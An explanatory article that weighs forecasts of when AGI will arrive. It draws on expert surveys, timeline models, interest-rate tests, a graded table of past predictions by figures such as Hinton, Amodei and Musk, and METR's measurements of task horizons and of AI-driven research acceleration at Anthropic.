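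Comparisons are more reliable when the same group answers the same question again. The median date for all tasks in AI Impacts' surveys was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in late 2024. It barely changed in the first six years, then moved 17 years earlier in about two years. The latest answers are two years old and predate every model that impressed Matt Shumer, so a survey today might well produce an earlier date.

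The Forecasting Research Institute's answers are newer, but some of them were dated within weeks. METR measures how long a software task AI can complete. At a success rate of 80% instead of 50%, that length was 1.5 hours when the institute's survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that scored 3.1 hours.

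Something similar may have happened in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November holds up, AI will have done this 14 years before that date. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that superforecasters have recently been the slowest of the expert groups to see progress coming, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that their distance from the industry makes them accurate.

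AI Impacts thinks its survey under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues it uses to find participants. If company researchers expect AGI sooner, the median for the whole field would be earlier than 2042. That earlier date might not be more accurate, because selection and shared information can skew the views of any group of insiders.

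### Do academics and industry disagree?

In 2025, AI companies and academics seemed clearly split over AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers, and over three-quarters of those who answered thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. In *Startups and academics clash*, Barfield (2025) contrasted this result with predictions by Altman and Amodei. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI at Cambridge, told him that the split may simply reflect who chooses to work for the companies.

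But the AAAI question was about a method, and a researcher can doubt that bigger versions of today's models will reach AGI while expecting someone to find the missing idea soon. A poll from October 2026, though too small to represent the field, shows that some do. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Just over half (52.4%) said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and another 19.4% in three to five. These last three shares add up to 66%, so at least 18% of the researchers must think AGI needs a breakthrough and also either expect it within five years or, inconsistently, believe it already exists.

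The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) makes the most direct comparison between industry and other experts. It reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of the computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals on its panel. This is evidence against the idea that everyone in the industry forecasts like Altman. But the panel could still differ greatly from the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic, since "industry" includes many people who don't build the most advanced models. Murphy and colleagues also found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the lab leaders' warnings.

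In the same paper, about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. So even a reader who trusted one expert completely would not get a firm date.

### How the fastest forecast works

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasoning, which makes its forecast easier to test than an executive's remark. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain a simple version of the forecast from August that predicts when AI will automate coding. It uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the model assumes that uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate.

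Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift would be 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 would double every five months, and that uplift would be 20 when a company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to code. For uplift minus 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so these estimates put that point in May 2028.

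The forecast date depends heavily on the inputs. With a doubling time of ten months, it moves to early 2030. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. An initial uplift of 1.2 with the original doubling time gives a date of spring 2029. Kokotajlo also drew on a survey in which Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4. He reasonably discounted it, but this outside forecast still relies partly on what insiders say about themselves.

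The three authors used the same fuller model but still disagreed. Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November. All the authors moved their date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Their simpler methods now give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The authors warn that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors.

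The AI Futures Project had moved its forecast the other way less than a year before. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. Forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, but a date that moves by years in both directions within twelve months is a poor basis for any decision that is hard to reverse.

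Other outsiders moved in the same direction in November without going as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows down, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than this, and equally bad if it fails when AI takes longer to arrive.

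### What do interest rates imply?

Bond investors put their own money behind their expectations about the future. In a 2024 working paper, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish propose using real interest rates (rates after inflation) to test whether investors expect transformative AI soon. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have little or no reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract money. If investors expected explosive growth or catastrophe soon, long-term real interest rates should be high.

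A standard formula in economics shows the size of the effect:

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance that everyone dies, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, growth is 1.5%, *γ* is 1 and the chance of extinction is zero, the interest rate is 2.5%. If growth rises to 15%, the rate rises to 16%. If growth stays at 1.5% but people expect a 10% yearly chance of extinction, the rate rises to 12.5%.

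*Transformative AI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) applies the same test and concludes that investors thought transformative AI improbable. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) looks for changes in investors' beliefs by examining US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if each release had convinced investors that explosive growth or disaster was closer.

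This is decent evidence that bond investors were not confident of AGI, but much weaker evidence that they ruled it out. In the example above, a 10% chance of 15% growth would raise the interest rate by only a little over one percentage point, and heavy government borrowing could do the same. The test could therefore easily miss investors who agree with the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, though it can detect investors as confident as Altman.

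Markets may also be slow to reflect expectations about AI. An investor who is sure that interest rates will rise sharply by 2030 can bet against long-term bonds, but she may lose money for years first, and if she expects extinction, she won't expect to collect. Markets are also partly segmented, because pension funds and insurers buy long-term bonds to match the payments they have promised, whatever they think of AI, while people with strong views about AI tend to buy shares in companies like Nvidia.

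The other half of the 2023 paper's test is share prices, which should rise for companies that own AGI and fall for companies that AGI could replace. The market looks more like this in 2026 than it did in 2023. Anthropic is worth about $2 trillion, and investors sold software shares in February. But a very profitable company could justify a high price and take business from software firms without ever building AGI.

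### Is the spending evidence?

Companies' spending on computing also looks like a forecast. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the inputs that have real predictive value, because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". Anthropic's computing commitments, which could ruin the company if demand stops growing, are such a bet.

The spending and the forecasts support each other. Barfield notes that predictions of AGI help to justify the money going into computing hardware and energy. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told him that businesses have made big investments "and they have to pay off", which gives them a reason to keep making the predictions. The money that Altman's forecast attracted is therefore not separate evidence for the forecast.

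An investment, like a second opinion, adds evidence only if the investor knew something besides the forecast. For example, a fund might have studied how customers use Claude before it bought Anthropic shares.

Forecasts can also affect when AGI arrives. Investors' money buys chips, and more computing power has so far produced better models, so a forecast that attracts investment may be partly self-fulfilling. Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's problems, under the heading "Forecasts Shape What They Predict". If investors lose faith, the companies will have less to spend and AGI may come later.

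### Within a working life

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, looked at five groups of forecasters. All had shortened their estimates in recent years, and none seemed especially reliable. The review concluded that the forecasts neither establish nor rule out AGI arriving soon, which still seems right.

For most people, the chance of AGI within their working lives matters more than whether it arrives soon. Under the expert panel's forecast, one of the slower ones, a graduate who is 22 in 2026 faces roughly a 20% chance of AGI by age 35, 40% by 46 and 60% by 61. A 50-year-old colleague who plans to retire at 67 faces about a one in four chance before then.

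AI could also change a career long before it meets anyone's definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that it would rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture and 11% with the rise of humans. The group's median date for AGI is 2050, but these forecasts add up to a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040.

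## How have earlier predictions by insiders and sceptics turned out?

Each side in this dispute likes to quote the other's worst predictions. Critics cite Elon Musk, who expected superhuman AI by the end of 2025, and enthusiasts cite Gary Marcus, who said deep learning was "hitting a wall" a year before GPT-4 appeared. For every prediction, from either side, the table below gives the original claim, its deadline, the outcome, and whether the person later reinterpreted the claim.

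| Who, and when | Original claim | Deadline | Outcome | Reinterpreted later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will do better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Wrong about the job | Yes, he said he had meant only reading images |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021 | A year-by-year account of AI up to 2026 | 2026 | Mostly right | No |
| Gary Marcus, 2022 | Deep learning "is hitting a wall" | None | Wrong, if it meant that progress would stall | Yes, he says he meant specific limits such as unreliability |
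| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | End of 2025 | It happened in July 2025 | No |
| Dario Amodei, 2023 | Over an hour's conversation, AI will be hard to tell from a well-educated person | 2026 | Right | No |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Wrong | He gave new dates in 2025 and 2026 |
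| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce and change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Mostly wrong | No, but "may" left him room |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Wrong | Yes, he narrowed it to Anthropic, then to many of its teams |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" will exist | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open | Amodei's 2026 forecast is later |
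| Authors of AI 2027, April 2025 | Figures for AI progress during 2025 | End of 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace | They corrected a graph and an estimate, and said so |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No AI system will do more than four of ten hard tasks | End of 2025 | Right | No |

The predictions in this table are famous or instructive ones, not a random sample, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Larger collections have the same problem. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve predictions about 2025, nine of which overestimated AI. Taylor warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from it.

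Forecasts of early AGI also fail sooner than forecasts of later AGI, even when they are more accurate. Suppose AGI arrives in 2032. A forecast of 2027 will have been publicly wrong since the end of that year, though it was only five years off, while a forecast of 2050 will have been eighteen years off.

### Did AI write 90% of the code?

In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he sensibly added that programmers would still decide what an app should do, how to design it and whether it was secure. But he did not limit the 90% to his own company.

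Six months later, AI was writing far less than 90% of the world's code. The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, which the chief executive of Claude's maker had made, and Claude gave it an F. It estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code, and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. These figures are rough because they come from a chatbot's summary of surveys, but they would have to be far too low for the prediction to have been right.

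In October Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. His interviewer, Marc Benioff of Salesforce, asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, and he answered that he meant many teams, "not uniformly". The forum post *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which draws partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, put the company's average closer to 50% of merged code, meaning code added to a shared codebase. The share may have been near 90% counting every script that somebody ran once and threw away, but few people would understand the claim that way.

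In early 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his prediction had come true "at least at some places", and that 90% of lines of code was a very weak criterion. He said people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would not need 90% of their software engineers. He has a point about the misreading, but he chose the criterion himself. He also said he had made the prediction eight or nine months earlier, although at least ten months had passed.

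Other people later dropped the deadline from Amodei's prediction. In February 2026 Mike Krieger, the head of Anthropic Labs, said Claude was writing "effectively 100%" of the code for most of the company's products, according to ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself*. The Indian Express' *‘Claude writing Claude’* quotes him comparing this favourably with Amodei's 90%, but says Amodei had predicted that AI would "eventually" write that much, a prediction that could hardly have failed.

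Anthropic's later figures were lower than Krieger's. Claude wrote about 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude Is Writing 80% of Its Own Code*. In late November, *앤트로픽 아모데이, “자유의지 AI에 넘기자는 건 터무니없다”…코드 90%는 클로드가 썼다* (송, 2026) put Claude's share above 90%. If both figures measure the same thing, Anthropic reached 90% between 14 and 20 months after Amodei spoke, instead of three to six. Even the critic in the forum post, who had guessed nine to fifteen months, was probably too optimistic.

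So Amodei correctly predicted the direction of change but not its speed, and what he predicted matters less than it sounds. METR (2026) lists reasons why a large increase in code need not bring an equal increase in useful work. AI may use twice as many lines as a person for the same job, or speed people up mainly on code that they would not otherwise have written. If a team writes 1,000 lines a week by hand and then has AI add 9,000 lines of tests and throwaway charts, AI writes 90% of the team's code, but the programmers still write as much as they did before.

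### Musk, Altman and Anthropic's official date

In January 2025, Altman predicted that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, said agents would do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. A year later, Newport concluded in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that this hadn't happened. His conclusion slightly understates the change in programming, where many people did start delegating work to agents in 2025. But Altman's prediction was about companies' output, and such a change is hard to find outside software.

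Taylor's collection shows that Musk made another forecast between his failed date of 2025 and his latest ones. In 2025 he said digital superintelligence, which he defined as smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and would otherwise come in 2026 "for sure". In November, shortly before that deadline, he announced that superintelligence had arrived, but a proof of one conjecture does not show that AI beats every human at everything.

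Anthropic's most important prediction can soon be checked. In March 2025 it told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, including intellectual abilities at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* identifies no other AI company with an official timeline. That same month, however, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations with 70% or 80% confidence that such systems were two, three or "maybe four" years away, which would allow for dates as late as 2029. Anyone judging Anthropic's prediction in 2027 could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which forecast they use.

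Anthropic's forecast should be judged by its own wording, because the company wrote it for a government that was making policy. By June 2026 Amodei expected powerful AI between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so he presumably no longer believes the official date of early 2027. A 2025 forum post on the 90% claim expressed concern that Anthropic would be slow to admit such a mistake. If the company says plainly that it was wrong about early 2027, its next forecast will deserve more trust.

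### How AI 2027 marked its own work

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI that automates coding and then improves itself into superintelligence during 2027. They included many checkable numbers, and early in 2026 they graded the ones for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

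The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, later concluded that AI had progressed at roughly 65% of the speed in the scenario. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It predicted annualized revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. It also gave OpenBrain, its fictional leading AI company, a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks the real leader was at most two months ahead.

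The 65% depends on some choices by the authors, who averaged within categories before combining them because seven of their fifteen predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75%. They had also published a graph of time horizons that contained an error. AI advanced at 104% of the predicted pace when measured against the corrected curve, but at 66% against the curve that readers saw in 2025. The 66% should count under the rule of scoring the original claim, though the authors deserve credit for disclosing both figures.

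Their financial predictions have held up well since. One of them said in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. They predicted that the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualized revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic now has nearly $70 billion in annualized revenue and a valuation of about $2 trillion.

The authors chose a title, *AI 2027*, that makes the forecast sound firmer than it was. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing (AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026)). By the time they published it, their rough median for the first big milestone was 2028. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, they can fairly say that they never thought its arrival by then was more likely than not.

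Kokotajlo already had some reputation as a forecaster, thanks to a 2021 blog post that described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a co-author of the scenario, says that he got nearly everything right. The exceptions it notes show that he underestimated what AI could do and overestimated its effect on society. American limits on chip exports to China and AI victories at the board game Diplomacy both came in late 2022, years earlier than he expected, while the wave of AI propaganda he predicted failed to appear.

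### The sceptics' record

In 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of everyday situations that GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, had failed to understand. In one, someone drinks cranberry juice mixed with a little grape juice, and GPT-3 continued the story by saying that the drinker died. Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander tried many of Marcus's published examples on newer models, which got most of them right. Marcus replied, correctly, that new failures were easy to find. Developers may also have trained the newer models on the old examples.

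Still, a list of mistakes shows only what one model can't do at the time. It becomes evidence of a lasting limit if later models keep making the same kind of mistake, as they have with invented facts. Marcus has been right about invented facts for years. He was less right in his 2022 article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", if readers took the title to mean that progress would soon stop. The article argued that bigger models alone would not become reliable, which he can still defend, but he gave no deadline or test that could settle the matter.

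Marcus does much better when he gives both. He has a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, about whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. In 2025 he predicted that no single system would manage more than four of them that year. This is the only one of the twelve predictions in Taylor's collection that she marks as fully right.

Panels of forecasters have often underestimated AI's test scores. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022. They expected about 13%, and the best model scored about 50%. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. AI specialists in the same tournament did only slightly better, giving it 8.6%.

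People who follow AI closely predicted its progress in 2025 well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 volunteers, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Most found the survey through a newsletter or on X, so they weren't an expert panel.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
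| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The volunteers who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in predicting next year's scores as those who expected such machines later. So a forecaster can be good at near-term predictions without being any better at predicting AGI, and that record can't show which long-term forecast to believe.

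Some sceptical predictions run to the end of 2027. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that nothing particularly scary will have happened by then and that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. Both predictions already look doubtful after the attack on Hugging Face and METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speed.

### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Hinton, who was then also working for Google, told a conference in Toronto that people "should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

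Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still want radiologists. The magazine Works in Progress reported that American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that the average radiologist earned $520,000, up 48% since 2015. According to the New York Times, the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than when Hinton made his forecast. Hospitals are also short of the technicians who position patients and run the machines, but that shortage isn't evidence against Hinton, because his forecast was only about the doctors who interpret scans.

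Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That may be a reasonable defence of a scientific forecast, since software can now match specialists at spotting some conditions and may yet learn to do the rest.

Being right about the direction does not justify Hinton's advice against training as a radiologist. An American who graduated from medical school in 2016 needed about five more years to qualify, and so would have started work in 2021, the year in which Hinton expected machines to be better than radiologists. Even if AI replaces every radiologist in 2035, that doctor will have had 14 years of well-paid work, which someone who took Hinton's advice would have given up.

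Hinton's advice also didn't follow from his forecast alone. A student could have accepted everything he said about deep learning and still sensibly become a radiologist. Hinton was predicting how well a machine would read an image, but the demand for radiologists depends on how many scans doctors order, who may legally sign a report, and how much of the job is other work, such as advising surgeons.

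### When is a new date honest?

Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher who writes about AI timelines, posted advice around the end of 2024 on how to plan if AGI was three years away. His median forecast for AI that could do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022 was the end of 2027. In February 2026 he added a note moving his median to the end of 2029. In November he moved it back to about the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report on the speed of research at Anthropic.

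He had good reasons to revise his forecast. He had expected AI to score about 85% on SWE-bench by June 2025, and it fell well short. In February he wrote that his numbers for 2025 had been a bit too high and that the progress had affected the real world less than he expected. He revised his forecast again when he saw evidence in the other direction. Kokotajlo's forecast has moved in a similar way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought his median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had improved its measurements, and by August his median was November 2027.

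Jurkovic's two latest dates aren't quite comparable, however, because the November one assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and the February note doesn't mention that condition. Taylor's collection shows that he had also been giving 2029 elsewhere during 2025, so for a while the advice in the post was to plan for a year he no longer believed in.

A forecaster can honestly keep pushing back her predicted date for AGI. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI every year until it arrives. The chance that it comes within three years is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so she will say "about three years" in 2024, 2025 and 2026. At the end of 2024 she gives AGI a 49% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, but if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, she must lower that to 20%. If ten years pass without AGI, an outcome she gave an 11% chance, she should start to doubt her 20% estimate.

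Musk can't use this defence, because he said "for sure". Moving a deadline is reasonable when the forecaster leaves the old date on record, admits that it was wrong or now looks unlikely, and names the evidence that changed their mind. The researcher at Redwood Research who was surprised by the newest models did this well. He said where he had been wrong, and that he now expected progress to be faster in 2026 than in 2025, rather than slower. A date that always moves in the same direction by about the same amount is a bad sign, because the forecaster could have predicted the next move.

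An honest revision can still leave readers worse off if they acted on the original forecast. Jurkovic advised people who were doing one thing so that they could do another later to consider starting the second right away. Anyone who left a degree for that reason in early 2025 would have learned a year later that he now expected AGI two years later than they had planned for.

### Do insiders err more on capability or on adoption?

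These cases suggest that insiders are better at predicting what AI will be able to do than what people will do with it. For example, Patel told Amodei in an interview that Amodei's 2023 forecast about AI holding an hour's conversation had been right. But Patel had assumed that such an AI would also automate large parts of white-collar work, and it hadn't.

Revenue is the main exception. Even the enthusiasts in Epoch AI's survey expected barely half of the revenue that the companies reached. People began paying for AI sooner than almost anyone predicted, but firms have not reorganised their work around it as quickly as Altman hoped. Revenue can grow without that reorganisation, since a law firm can buy a thousand subscriptions without replacing any of its lawyers.

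Patel doubts that slow adoption is a separate problem from AI's limited capability. He points out that an AI can read a company's files in minutes and that a firm can copy one that works, so it should be easier to take on than a new employee, yet companies hire people all the time. He suspects that AI still lacks something important, such as the ability to learn a job over several months, and that its makers blame adoption for this gap.

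Amodei answered that individual developers and small start-ups adopt Claude Code many months before large companies do, although it is the same product. At large companies, lawyers and security staff have to approve it first, and managers have to justify the cost. This shows that some of the delay has nothing to do with the technology, but not how much, because a start-up with a new codebase may also be giving Claude easier work than a bank with forty years of old software.

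## Can outsiders confirm what the companies say about the speed of progress?

In June 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much its models speed up its work. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. On a recurring test of making training code run faster, its best model reached about 52 times the original speed, compared with about three times a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* points out that nobody had audited these figures and that Anthropic released them days after it filed to go public. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

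Outsiders can check such claims by testing the models a company releases, or by persuading the company to show them its internal data. METR, the research organisation whose trend line Matt Shumer used in his essay, has done both.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives software tasks to human experts and uses the time they need as a measure of difficulty. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original collection combined three sets of tasks. The easiest take a developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest are research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. This range lets METR use a single scale to compare GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, with models that write complex programs.

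METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model. The model succeeds less often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is four hours and *k* is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, so its "80% horizon" is one hour. These are the hours a person would take, and the AI may finish in minutes.

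Until recently, horizons doubled about every seven months, which is roughly threefold growth a year. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new version, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year but forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

METR's newest estimates are the least reliable. It estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice that of the leading model two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR has too few long tasks to tell a very good model from an excellent one. Its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

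A few tasks can also distort the curve. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. Its estimated 50% horizon was still 59 minutes, because failing every task lasting two to four hours lowered the whole curve. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites an analysis by Alexander Barry, who found that METR's type of curve predicts results at least as well as the alternatives, but that other reasonable curves give substantially different horizons.

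### Do Marcus's objections hold?

Gary Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar, but METR also publishes 80% horizons, and these have grown at a similar rate. Witkin, one of the benchmark's harshest critics, accepts that they have in *Against the METR graph*. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, which is at least five times shorter. If horizons kept growing tenfold a year, AI would close a fivefold gap in eight or nine months.

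Marcus's objection is stronger when a job needs near-perfect work. On the example curve above, the model with a four-hour horizon reaches 99% success only on tasks that take a person less than two and a half minutes. At tenfold growth a year, the 99% horizon would take two years to reach four hours. METR's data also provide little evidence about success rates that high.

He also objects that the tasks are all software, which is largely true. Witkin adds that they are unlike much real software work too. A computer can score every one of them, none requires working with other AI agents, and few penalize a single mistake. METR's Joel Becker told an AI Engineer conference that the people METR times are relevant experts but have little context on the particular task. A company's own programmer might finish the same job much faster, and the AI's horizon would be shorter if measured against her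 time.

So an accountant can't learn much about her own job from a time horizon. But the companies' boldest claim is that AI speeds up AI research, and much of that research is programming.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Tests of released models can't show how good the unreleased ones are. The closest outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October.

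They interviewed about 15 key employees and got most of the data they asked for. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reprints METR's summary of the data, which included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, past gains in the efficiency of algorithms, headcount, the amount of code each team wrote, spending on AI agents and internal staff surveys.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

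METR based its overall conclusion partly on evidence it could not publish. Most of the staff on the project now think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x. The team had reasons to expect a smaller speed-up, since research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

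METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On a simple reading, if Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace, it would move at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and contributes little entirely on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change.

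### How firm is "twice as fast"?

The range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers statistical noise within one way of analysing the scores. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its own index suggests, in which case the index overstates the recent speedup. For example, a gain of 20 points a year is twice the earlier pace if the models used to gain 10, but only about 1.4 times that pace if they used to gain 14. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to popular tests less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison with those competitors, rather than the index, could be misleading.

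Before METR's assessment, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised nearly the opposite worry about the jump in scores that came with Claude Mythos Preview. It suggested that Anthropic might be tuning its models to its internal tests, or might have built a larger model than usual. METR's finding on computing power counts against the second explanation, but outsiders would need to run their own tests on the new models to settle the first.

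Outsiders can't yet confirm the speed of progress for the models that matter most here. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR got 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. METR had the unreleased models' scores from Anthropic but lacked unrestricted access to the models. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace has otherwise stayed the same.

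The index also favours tasks that are easy to grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani note METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks. But METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work. METR studied only one company, so its estimate can't be applied to OpenAI or Google.

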